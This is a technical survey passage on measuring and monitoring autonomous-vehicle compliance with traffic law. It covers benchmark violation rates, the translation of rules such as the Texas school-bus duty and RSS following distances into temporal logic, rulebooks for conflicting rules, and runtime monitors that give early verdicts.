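Smirnova and colleagues also report compliance regardless of whether the planner reached its destination. PlanT-2-FT obeyed the sign in 96.6% of the 5,800 scenes, but in only about 81% of those at crosswalks and roundabouts. Those two types make up 7% of the scenes but 36% of the violations. The average could hide even worse failures. Crosswalks make up 1/29 of the scenes, so a planner that never yielded at them but obeyed every other sign would also score 96.6%.

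The compliance figures should be treated with some caution because the test with hidden signs gives different ones. With the signs visible, PlanT-2-FT complied in 90.3% of those 580 scenes and in 100% of the crosswalk scenes. The joint scores from the two analyses nearly agree, so the researchers may have counted compliance differently when a car did not finish its drive. But that would not easily explain why this test's overall figure is lower and its crosswalk figure higher. If the true crosswalk rate were 81%, the planner would have about a 1.5% chance of passing all 20 crosswalk scenes in the smaller test.

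The joint score has its own weakness, since it mixes illegal driving with poor driving. For one sign that limits the directions a car may take, PlanT-2-FT had 100% compliance but a joint score of 36.0%, because it often crashed or left the road. Across all scenes, it obeyed the sign but failed to arrive in 24.7%, and broke the sign's rule in 3.4%. A developer needs both figures to know whether to work on sign-reading or steering.

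*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model that does well overall but fails one rule. It checks a driving model against the UK Highway Code. After imitation training, the model had an overall violation rate of 7.07%. Its average score was 0.92 for safe speed and 0.75 for safe distance, but −1.0 for the hierarchy of road users, the principle that those who can do the most harm bear the most responsibility. The average covers only the moments when the rule applies, and −1.0 appears to be the lowest possible score, so the model seems to have broken the rule every time. Further training that rewarded compliance with the rules raised this score to between 0.88 and 1.0, depending on the method. Leaving this rule out of the rewards made compliance with it substantially worse, so training on the other rules did not make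 up for the omission.

### A rule monitor on high-ranking driving systems

A study of the CARLA leaderboard provides an example, missing from TrafficSignBench, of a planner that scores well and still breaks rules. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) checked the three top-ranked systems from June 2022, InterFuser, TCP and LAV, against nine rules based on Virginia's driving code.

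The SGSM monitor represents each moment as a scene graph. Its nodes are things such as cars, lanes and stop signs, and its links are relations such as "is in" or "controls". A rule is a condition on how the graphs may change over time. For the stop-sign rule, the monitor detects when a stop sign begins to control the car's lane. If the car leaves the sign's control without having stopped, the monitor reports a violation.

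Three of the nine rules contain a threshold, and the researchers tried three values for each, so there were 15 checks in total. Each system drove ten routes in simulation while the monitor checked it twice a second. Creating and checking one graph took about 0.36 seconds on a server, which fits within that interval. The monitor counted only the first violation of each check on each route, for a maximum of 150 per system. InterFuser had 72, LAV 65 and TCP 51. The results table in less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the study's code release, shows how unevenly these were spread:

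| Rule | InterFuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a stop sign | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Stay out of the oncoming lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Leave a junction within 5 seconds | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Leave a junction within 10 seconds | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not drive fast within 4 metres of the vehicle ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

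*(Routes with a violation, out of ten.)*

Not all of these violations are bad driving. Toledo and colleagues reviewed the 17 routes on which a car stopped "without a reason" and found only nine of the stops unjustifiable. In four cases the car stopped for a stationary vehicle slightly more than 7 metres ahead, which did not count as a reason under the rule, and in another four a traffic light was just changing from red. TCP's eight junction violations all disappeared when the limit rose from 5 to 10 seconds. The steering rule, meant to keep cars from drifting off the road, was broken on all 30 routes. It forbids steering right in the rightmost lane outside junctions, so a car that follows a right-hand bend presumably breaks it.

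The stop-sign result is more reliable, because the monitor's rule is more lenient than the law. It counts a stop well before the line, and a single stop for two signs in a row. The monitor could miss a stop of less than half a second if it fell between two checks, but such a short stop would hardly count as a proper one. The monitor also took its information directly from the simulator, so errors in detecting signs could not have affected the result.

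The number of violations also depends on whether a monitor keeps counting after the first one. The first version of SGSM stopped after one violation per check and route, so crossing into the oncoming lane 20 times on a route counted as one violation. In *The SGSM framework*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) extended it to detect when a violation ends and count later ones separately. In 30 test drives with three CARLA systems, the new version found almost 1,400 violations, about 47 per drive, and the longest lasted 9.25 minutes.

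*SD4AS*, a later dissertation by Toledo (2025), reports both driving scores and stop-sign infractions. Toledo trained TCP further on ordinary driving data and ran it on ten routes in the same simulated town as the first study. It had driving scores between 76 and 79 and committed about one stop-sign infraction per route. When the training also penalised breaking the stop-sign rule, infractions fell by 38% on average, but the driving score rose by only 5%. Someone who looked only at the score could easily have missed both the problem and most of the improvement. After the shortest of three training periods, the version trained with the penalty got stuck 0.09 times per route, while the version trained without it never did.

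Newer systems also break basic rules. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tests two end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, in 100 simulated scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians or cyclists. Both ran many red lights, even in clear, sunny weather. Their scores of 11.85 and 15.27 are not comparable with Bench2Drive scores because *Safe2Drive* also penalizes faults such as hitting work-zone objects and failing to slow down before a collision.

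*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a difficult benchmark, but it mainly tests hazard response rather than rule compliance. It uses image editing to add hazards, such as a collapsed road surface, to recordings of real driving, and its test set contains 3,181 of the edited scenes. Seven planners proposed paths that entered the danger area in 78% to 92% of scenes. Only 3.6% of the scenes involve signals and similar rules, and even there the benchmark checks whether the path avoids a marked area, which is narrower than checking whether the planner followed the rule.

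### Several rules at once

Obeying one rule sometimes means breaking another. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the opposite side of the road to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Their benchmark checks each drive against up to 19 objectives, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable, and ranks them by priority.

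Each objective that a drive violates adds 2^m to its error value, where m is the number of lower-priority objectives. Violating an objective with three others ranked one after another below it adds 8, while violating all three of those adds 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Meeting less important objectives therefore can't make up for violating a more important one in the same drive, although it can in a weighted average.

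The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner and a PPO planner supplied with MetaDrive, running each scenario 30 times with different speeds and other settings. In the common scenarios with a pedestrian, the rule-based planner broke at least one objective in 86.4% of runs and the PPO planner in 97.7%. The software searched for settings that cause failures, and passing slightly too close to another car counted as breaking an objective, so these figures don't estimate everyday violation rates.

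The combinations of broken objectives are more informative. In those same scenarios, the rule-based planner produced 291 different combinations and PPO 350. In one scenario, the tested car was going straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turned left. In one run, the tested car failed to yield and crashed, breaking the objectives for collisions, distance ahead and time to collision. In another, it swerved and avoided the crash, but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. Both runs would count as failures in a pass-or-fail test, although the first calls for work on yielding and the second on evasive steering.

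Chang and colleagues also tested their definitions of the rules against human judgement. They used an existing dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible drives. Their ranking matched the majority's choice in about 81% of pairs, close to the 84% or so at which a typical individual agrees with the majority. Some disagreements concerned blame. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving to keep a distance, while most people preferred the car to hold its course.

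The researchers then changed one definition at a time:

| Change to the definition | Agreement with people | Different drive preferred | Different rule decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: define "ahead", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
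| Correct side of the road: check only the car's centre instead of its whole body | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

A car with two wheels over the centre line is on the wrong side of the road under the original definition, but not under the last one. The change to "ahead", "left" and "right" altered which rule decided the outcome in 251 comparisons, although agreement with people moved by less than a percentage point. A developer checking which rule a planner had broken could therefore get a different answer from the same drive.

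## Writing traffic rules so that a computer can check them

Traffic laws use terms such as "safe distance" and "stop" without defining them in metres or seconds. People can usually apply them anyway, but a rule checker works from measurements, so whoever writes it must turn each term into a measurable condition.

### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into temporal logic in four steps. They first collected the legal sources for each rule, including traffic regulations, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then rewrote the rule in precise everyday language, including when it applies, so that lawyers could check it without reading formulas. Next they defined the conditions the rule depends on, such as whether two cars are in the same lane. Finally, they combined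 these conditions into a formula.

The same steps work for the Texas duty to stop and wait for a school bus whose signals are on. Whether a car complied depends mainly on the state of the signals, the distance to the bus, and the speeds of both vehicles. The duty contains no numerical thresholds, so the engineer has to choose them, including the speed below which a car counts as stopped.

According to Maierhofer and colleagues, traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with incomplete evidence. They argue that precise rules make sense for automated vehicles, which record what happens around them. But even when a recording shows that a car was 18 metres behind a truck, someone still has to decide whether that distance was safe.

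### Signal temporal logic and the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, as in "the speed is at most 0.2 m/s". Larger formulas combine these statements using "not", "and" and "or", and time operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

An STL formula also has a margin, called robustness. The formula holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative, and the size of the margin shows by how much. The table uses the definitions from *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024). A and B stand for any two formulas, and v is the car's speed.

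| Formula | When it holds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| **v ≤ 0.2** | The speed is at most 0.2 m/s | 0.2 − v |
| **not A** | A does not hold | The margin of A with the opposite sign |
| **A and B** | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| **A or B** | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| **always A** | A holds at every moment in a chosen interval | The smallest margin of A in the interval |
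| **eventually A** | A holds at some moment in the interval | The largest margin of A in the interval |
| **A until B** | B holds at some moment in the interval, and A holds up to then | For each moment, take the smaller of B's margin then and A's smallest margin so far; the result is the largest of these |

Suppose a waiting car has speeds of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 m/s at three successive moments. The margins of "v ≤ 0.2" are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so "always v ≤ 0.2" has a margin of −0.3 and "eventually v ≤ 0.2" has a margin of 0.2. The interval can also lie in the past, as in "the signals have been on throughout the last 3 seconds".

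Margins distinguish a car that nearly broke a rule from one that was never close, whereas a pass-or-fail check treats both as passing. Innes and Ramamoorthy use this to estimate how often a simulated car breaks a rule when violations are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Their method uses margins to pick out the simulation runs that came closest to a violation, copies each one up to its closest point, and simulates the rest of the run again with different sensor errors.

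Some traffic rules are written in logics closely related to STL. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. The German rules described below use metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals. Lin, Li and Althoff note in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) that formulas in metric temporal logic are easy to rewrite in STL when time advances in fixed steps.

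### The school bus duty as a formula

A simple version of the school bus duty is: whenever the signals have been on for the last 3 seconds and the bus is within range, the car's speed is at most 0.2 m/s. In symbols,

G( H[0,3] s ∧ (d ≤ R) → (v ≤ 0.2) )

G means "always", H[0,3] means "throughout the last 3 seconds", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The variable d is the distance to the bus, and R is the chosen range. Because the lights flash, s has to mean that the signals are operating rather than that a lamp is lit at that instant. Otherwise s would keep turning false and might never stay true for 3 seconds.

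This formula catches a car that stops for the bus, waits two seconds and drives on, because the car's speed rises above 0.2 m/s while the signals are still on. The engineer chose the 3 seconds, the 0.2 m/s and the range R, none of which are in the law. The speed threshold allows for measurement error, since the estimated speed of a stationary car is rarely exactly zero. But it also lets a car creep forward 4 metres in 20 seconds without a violation.

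The 3 seconds are meant to give the car time to stop, but no single waiting time works for every approach. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) and is 35 metres from the bus when the signals come on. If it reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops lawfully after 3.75 seconds, more than 7 metres from the bus. But after 3 seconds it is still moving at 3 m/s, so the formula counts a violation if R is, say, 20 metres. A car that starts from the same place and never brakes reaches the bus after 2.7 seconds. If the range covers only buses still ahead of the car, the formula never applies to this car, even though it had room to stop.

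A longer waiting time would clear the first car, but let even more cars like the second go unreported. It would be better to add a separate rule for the approach, under which a car must not reach the bus while the signals are on if it could have stopped with reasonable braking when they came on. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff treat yellow traffic lights similarly in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, where a car has to stop for a yellow light only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s².

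The formula also reports a violation when a car lawfully drives on while the signals are still on, after the bus has started moving or its driver has waved the car past. "Until" can express the full duty: after stopping, the car's speed stays at or below 0.2 m/s until the signals are turned off, the bus moves or its driver waves the car past. The standard "until" requires one of these events to happen, so if a recording ends while children are still boarding, a car fails the check even though it has waited correctly. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until" that also accepts waiting to the end of the recording.

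Margins can also mislead, because this formula mixes metres with metres per second. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of A's margin with the sign reversed and B's margin. If the range is 20 metres and the signals have been on for long enough, a car 10 metres from the bus at 2 m/s has a margin of −1.8, which comes from its speed. A car 19 metres away at 10 m/s has a margin of −1, because it is only 1 metre inside the range. The faster car therefore appears to commit the milder violation. Scaling the quantities to comparable units would reduce the problem, as would reporting the speed margin separately whenever the rule applies.

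Some conditions have no obvious margin. For example, two cars are either in the same lane or not, and the distance to the lane marking does not show whether one of them is about to leave the lane. Lin and colleagues simulate many paths the car could take over the next few moments and calculate how often the condition keeps its current value. They scale the result to between −1 and 1, then train a statistical model to estimate it fast enough for use during a drive. The margin depends on how well the simulated paths represent what the car might do.

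### A safe following distance

An engineer can also derive a threshold from physics, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the aim is to find checkable rules and prove mathematically that a car following them avoids collisions.

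For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v₁ + a·ρ)² / (2·b₁) − v₂² / (2·b₂)

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car has speed v₁ and the front car v₂. The formula assumes the worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b₂, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at b₁ or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

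With both cars at 20 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car, this gives

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the actual gap is 35 metres, the margin is −5.4 metres. A negative margin does not by itself mean that the rear car has broken an RSS rule, because another car may have just cut in ahead of it. RSS then requires a proper response, which means that after its reaction time the rear car must brake at b₁ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start while the distance is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b₂.

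The proof holds only if these assumptions do, and the required distance depends heavily on them. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the distance rises to 45.4 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it falls to 22 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that keeping such a distance would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

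The German motorway rules use a similar formula with much more lenient values. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car, and no acceleration during the reaction time. With both cars at 20 m/s, the required distance is 7 metres. A car following at 20 metres would pass this check by 13 metres but fall about 20 metres short of the distance required in the RSS example.

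RSS also has a different legal status. Its inventors present it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. The German intersection study argues that RSS has no legal basis because it does not come from national law. A car that follows RSS can still run a stop sign on an empty road, so RSS cannot replace traffic rules.

### German and British rules in practice

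Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on several seconds of recorded driving from each of more than 2,500 vehicles. Most of the data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
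| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| **All of these rules** | 36.56% |

63.4% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, so very few vehicles broke more than one. The required safe distance grows quickly when the rear car is faster, which may explain the low figure for that rule. Two cars at 20 m/s need only 7 metres between them, but a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 24 metres.

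The three perfect results are weak evidence of good driving, because the recordings did not include the situations that would test those rules, such as congestion. They do suggest that these three formulas raise few false alarms in ordinary traffic. The overall result is more of a problem for using the rules in a monitor. If an automated car drove like these people, the monitor would report so many violations that engineers would struggle to find the serious ones.

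The intersection study covers stop signs, traffic lights and priority. Its stop-sign rule is the German rule most similar to the school bus formula. Before passing the stop line, a car must have stood still less than 1 metre from it for 3 seconds. "Still" means no faster than 0.1 m/s, ten times the tolerance in the motorway study. The researchers label all these values as user-defined. The rule would fail a car that stopped for ten seconds 1.5 metres from the line and then drove on.

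In recordings from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. The vehicles that broke it usually rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

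The UK Highway Code is harder to translate because much of it is advice to a human reader. Harper and colleagues estimate that a single rule could easily need five to ten separate checks. They translate simple clauses directly into logic. For example, a driver should not get "too close" to a vehicle before overtaking it, and they interpret "too close" as closer than the driver's thinking distance plus braking distance. When a clause depends on a more complex judgement, they first build a physical model of the manoeuvre.

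One such clause tells drivers to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before they overtake. How much clear road a car needs depends on how sharply it pulls out and cuts back in, and an outside checker may not know what the car intends to do. Harper and colleagues therefore simulated three overtakes and checked each under three assumed driving styles:

| Simulated overtake | Clear distance at the start | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
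|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Near miss** | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Collision** | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car followed the same path each time, which matched the nominal style. If the checker assumes an aggressive style, it passes the near miss, in which the two cars came within a metre of each other. If it assumes a relaxed style, it fails even the safe overtake. A checker could avoid this ambiguity by using the planned path, if the developer makes it available.

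Other clauses concern only what a driver thinks. For example, the Highway Code tells drivers not to assume they can simply follow an overtaking vehicle. Harper and colleagues did not translate such clauses, because no external measurement can show what a driver assumed. A checker could test whether the following driver had enough clear road to overtake, but that would be a different rule from the one in the Code.

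### Exceptions and local differences

Exceptions can take up more of a formula than the basic rule. On a German motorway, for example, a car may not drive faster than a vehicle in a lane to its left. Maierhofer and colleagues add three exceptions. A car may drive slightly faster if the traffic on the left is queuing or moving slowly. It may also drive faster if a broad line separates the lanes, or if it is on an access ramp and the main traffic is flowing freely.

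Each exception adds more terms to define. In this study, "slightly" faster means less than 20 km/h faster, and "congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane at no more than 10 km/h. If only two slow vehicles are ahead, this does not count as congestion, and a car that passes on the right may break the rule.

Researchers also limit the situations their rules cover. The intersection rules assume a clear view of the intersection and omit pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, a monitor using these rules reports a violation even though the red light no longer applies. The monitor needs to detect when the rules' assumptions fail and withhold its result.

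Different countries and states need different rules, but they can often share definitions. Maierhofer and colleagues define conditions such as "at a standstill" separately from the rules that use them, so that engineers can reuse them for other national laws. For the school bus duty, Texas and Georgia could share definitions of speed and distance, but they would need different conditions for when an oncoming driver must stop, because they treat roads with a centre turn lane differently. The checker must also apply the version of the law in force, because a formula can become wrong when the law changes.

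### When rules conflict

A car sometimes has to cross a double solid line to avoid a collision. An engineer could write this as an exception to the line-crossing rule, but the number of exceptions would grow quickly if each rule had to list every rule that might override it.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules instead, as *ScenicRules* later did. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises as the violation gets worse. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Avoiding a collision therefore justifies crossing the line, however long the car spends on the wrong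 side.

A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. When a car passes a stationary vehicle in a narrow street, it may have to choose between staying in its lane and leaving enough space. If the rulebook does not rank these two rules, the developer can choose which to put first. In tests of the planner, ranking space first made the car cross the lane boundary, while ranking lane keeping first made it pass too close to the stationary vehicle.

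For monitoring, ranking rules has an advantage over writing exceptions into the formulas. With an exception, a permitted line crossing doesn't appear in the results. With a rulebook, the checker can report that the car crossed the line and that a more important rule justified it. An engineer can then see whether a planner keeps getting into situations where it has to break a rule.

The order of priorities can also encode decisions that many people would dispute. In another test, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane because this gave it more distance to slow down before the collision. When avoiding a collision that was its own fault had higher priority, it stayed in its lane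 and hit the vehicle driving against traffic there, which reduced its blame but made the impact faster.

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices, and that regulators should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate. This seems right for choices that shift harm from one person to another. Regulators would have a lot to decide, since the researchers estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. The researchers worked at the developer nuTonomy, whose own software used about 15 rules and operated in a limited area.

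They also suggest starting with an international rulebook and adding local rules. They prove that adding a rule preserves existing preferences between outcomes if the new rule has the lowest priority. But a local rule against passing a stopped school bus would then rank below comfort and progress, so a car could pass the bus to save time. Developers would have to rank the rule higher, which can change decisions the planner previously made correctly, so they would have to test those decisions again.

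### Deriving requirements with a language model

Translating hundreds of rules by hand takes a lot of expert work, and the translations need updating whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Tongji University and other institutions used a language model for part of this work. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and built a hierarchy of 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection".

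The method first uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to check each provision against each tag and determine whether the provision describes a situation that includes the tag. The researchers left the model unchanged but trained a short extra input for each tag, which helps the model distinguish it from similar tags. Given a driving scene, the method then retrieves every provision whose tags are all present in the scene, and the model rewrites these provisions as lists of what the car must or must not do.

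Jian and colleagues tested the matching against tags that people had assigned. The method found about 95% of the correct tags (a recall of 0.953), and about 76% of the tags it assigned were correct (a precision of 0.763). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.804. The best alternative, which gave the same model relevant passages from a document on traffic scenarios, scored 0.513.

This is a large improvement, but the remaining errors matter for a safety check. Because retrieval requires all of a provision's tags to be present, an extra tag can make the method miss a rule that applies, even when recall is high. For example, if the method wrongly tags a traffic light provision with "intersection", it will not retrieve that provision at a light between intersections. A missing tag can make a rule apply too widely. About one in four assigned tags is wrong, so if the tags are used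 for retrieval uncorrected, missed rules could be the more common problem, and they are harder to notice than false alarms.

The second stage also makes errors. The researchers compared the model's requirements with human-written ones for 896 combinations of tags. Word overlap, again measured as an F1 score, was 0.733 for things a car must do and 0.772 for things it must not do. The best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. These scores do not show what share of the requirements is legally correct. "Stop for the bus" shares most of its words with "stop for the bus until its signals are off", but a car could satisfy the first by stopping for two seconds. A correct requirement in different words could also score poorly.

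The output is also text rather than a formula, so someone still has to choose thresholds like the 3 seconds and 0.2 m/s in the school bus rule. The method could save time by producing a first draft, but lawyers and engineers would need to check each requirement and the situations in which it applies before anyone used it in a monitor.

Jian and colleagues used the method in an onboard monitor at a Chinese driving competition, where 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and that more than half failed to yield to road users with priority. The researchers say that experts verified all the results. This is good evidence that the reported violations were real, but checking the reports alone would not reveal violations of rules the method failed to retrieve.

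## How a monitor reaches a verdict and when it is wrong

A runtime monitor has to evaluate its formula during the drive, when the car could still break a rule it has obeyed so far. The monitor also depends on the information it receives, so it can reach a wrong verdict even when the formula is right.

### Verdicts on an unfinished drive

If a car must stay still while a bus's signals are on, a single movement breaks the rule, and nothing the car does later can change that. A monitor can detect a violation of this "always" rule at any moment, but it cannot confirm compliance until the signals go off, because the car may still move. Under an "eventually" rule, such as one requiring a car to stop at some point before a line, the car complies as soon as it stops and breaks the rule only if it reaches the line without stopping.

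*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that calculates the lowest and highest margins a formula could have once an unfinished record is complete. The method allows every future measurement the full range of values it could take. If the upper bound is negative, every possible continuation breaks the rule, so the verdict is "violated". If the lower bound is positive, every continuation satisfies the rule, so the verdict is "satisfied". When zero lies between the bounds, the verdict is "not yet decided".

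The simple school bus formula limits the car to 0.2 m/s whenever the signals have been on for the last 3 seconds and the bus is within range. If the signals came on five seconds ago, the bus is well within range, and the monitor reads the speed once a second, the margin at each reading is 0.2 minus the speed. For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, the worst possible margin is −39.8.

| Reading | Speed (m/s) | Margin now | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
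|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.2 | −39.8 | 0.2 | Not yet decided |
| **2** | 0 | 0.2 | −39.8 | 0.2 | Not yet decided |
| **3** | 0.5 | −0.3 | −39.8 | −0.3 | Violated |
| **4** | 2.0 | −1.8 | −39.8 | −1.8 | Violated |

The upper bound is the smallest margin so far, so it can only stay the same or fall. If the car stopped again at the fifth reading, the margin at that moment would return to 0.2, but the upper bound would stay at −1.8. If the record ended there, the lower bound would also rise to −1.8, because no measurements would remain.

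A monitor that can report only a pass or a fail must still give one of those verdicts when a case is undecided. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a "weak" view, under which a record passes if some continuation would satisfy the rule, and a "strong" view, under which it fails if some continuation would break the rule. At the first two readings, the waiting car passes under the weak view and fails under the strong one. Anyone comparing logs from two monitors therefore needs to check which view each one uses.

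The whole-drive verdict also stays at "violated" after the first breach, so it cannot show a second one. To count repeated violations, a monitor can evaluate the part of the formula inside "always" again at each reading and log when its margin drops below zero and when it recovers. The monitor can also give each encounter with a bus its own verdict, which becomes final when the bus's signals turn off.

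### Rules with a deadline

The part of the school bus formula inside "always" refers only to the present and the last 3 seconds, so a monitor can evaluate it immediately. A rule with a deadline is harder to evaluate. For example, if a car must stop within 4 seconds of the signals coming on, the monitor has no data at the start of those 4 seconds on what the car will do.

The monitoring tool in *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) deals with this by postponing the check. It rewrites a condition on the next 4 seconds as one on the last 4 seconds. If the signals came on 4 seconds ago, the car must have been at a standstill at some moment since. The result is the same, but it arrives 4 seconds later. A car that keeps driving at 13 m/s travels 52 metres in that time and may already have passed the bus.

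The bounds can confirm compliance sooner, when the car stops. But neither method can confirm that the car missed the deadline until the deadline has passed. The rewriting also needs a fixed time limit, and the duty to wait until the bus turns off its signals has none.

### Keeping the calculation small

A monitor on a vehicle cannot store the whole drive and recalculate everything at each reading. For an "always" rule with no time limit, it needs only the smallest margin so far. For "A until B", two stored numbers are enough. Let a and b be the latest margins of A and B, m the smallest margin of A so far, and u the best result so far. At each reading, the monitor updates

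m = min(m, a), then u = max(u, min(m, b))

Rules about a recent period, such as the last 3 seconds, need a little more memory. At 85 readings a second, 3 seconds contain 255 readings, and comparing all of them each time a new one arrives would be wasteful. Deshmukh and colleagues use a method that keeps only the readings that could still become the minimum. When a new reading arrives, the method discards every earlier one that is at least as large, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It also discards the oldest reading once that reading leaves the window. The first reading left in the list is always the minimum.

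Suppose a monitor needs the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead over the last three readings, and the gaps are 25, 22, 24, 27 and 21 metres. The monitor keeps a list of readings that are, or could become, the minimum. When 22 arrives, it replaces 25. The monitor then adds 24 and 27 behind 22, because either could become the minimum after 22 leaves the window. When 21 arrives, 22 has left the window, and the monitor discards 24 and 27 because 21 is smaller and newer, leaving only 21. Each reading enters and leaves the list at most once, so the average work per reading does not grow with the length of the window.

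Early verdicts also save time before release. Deshmukh and colleagues monitored simulations of automotive control systems and stopped each one as soon as its verdict was final. The simulations typically took several hours, and stopping them early saved 10% to 20% of that time in most experiments. Monitoring added less than 1%.

### Warnings before a violation

A final verdict of "violated" comes too late to prevent the violation. To give a warning, a monitor has to predict what happens next, and Deshmukh and colleagues caution that the value computed from that prediction has no formal guarantee.

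The simplest prediction is the planner's own path. If a car is standing behind a bus and its plan contains speeds of 0, 0.5 and 2.0 m/s, a monitor can calculate the margin of −1.8 before the car moves. However, a planner may produce a new plan ten times a second, so some warnings will be about plans the car never carries out.

Lin and colleagues instead base their margin on how likely a condition is to keep its current value. During a drive, their trained model estimates this likelihood from the current measurements alone. The estimate can have the wrong sign, so they also test the condition directly and, if the sign is wrong, replace the estimate with a value near zero. The sign therefore shows whether the condition holds now, and the size shows how likely it is to last. A positive margin that shrinks from one reading to the next can serve as a warning.

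*SENTIL* estimates the probability that a formula holds. It uses past sensor errors to model how far a reading may be from the truth. For each new reading, it generates many possible true values, evaluates the formula on each, and takes the share that satisfy it as the estimate. In a 15-minute simulated drive, one rule required a 99% chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds. At a crowded junction, the car was still within its lane limits, but uncertainty about where pedestrians would walk lowered the estimate to 94%. The car slowed down, and the estimate rose back above the threshold within 1.8 seconds.

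Precise probabilities take a lot of computation. The paper gives the number of samples needed for an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

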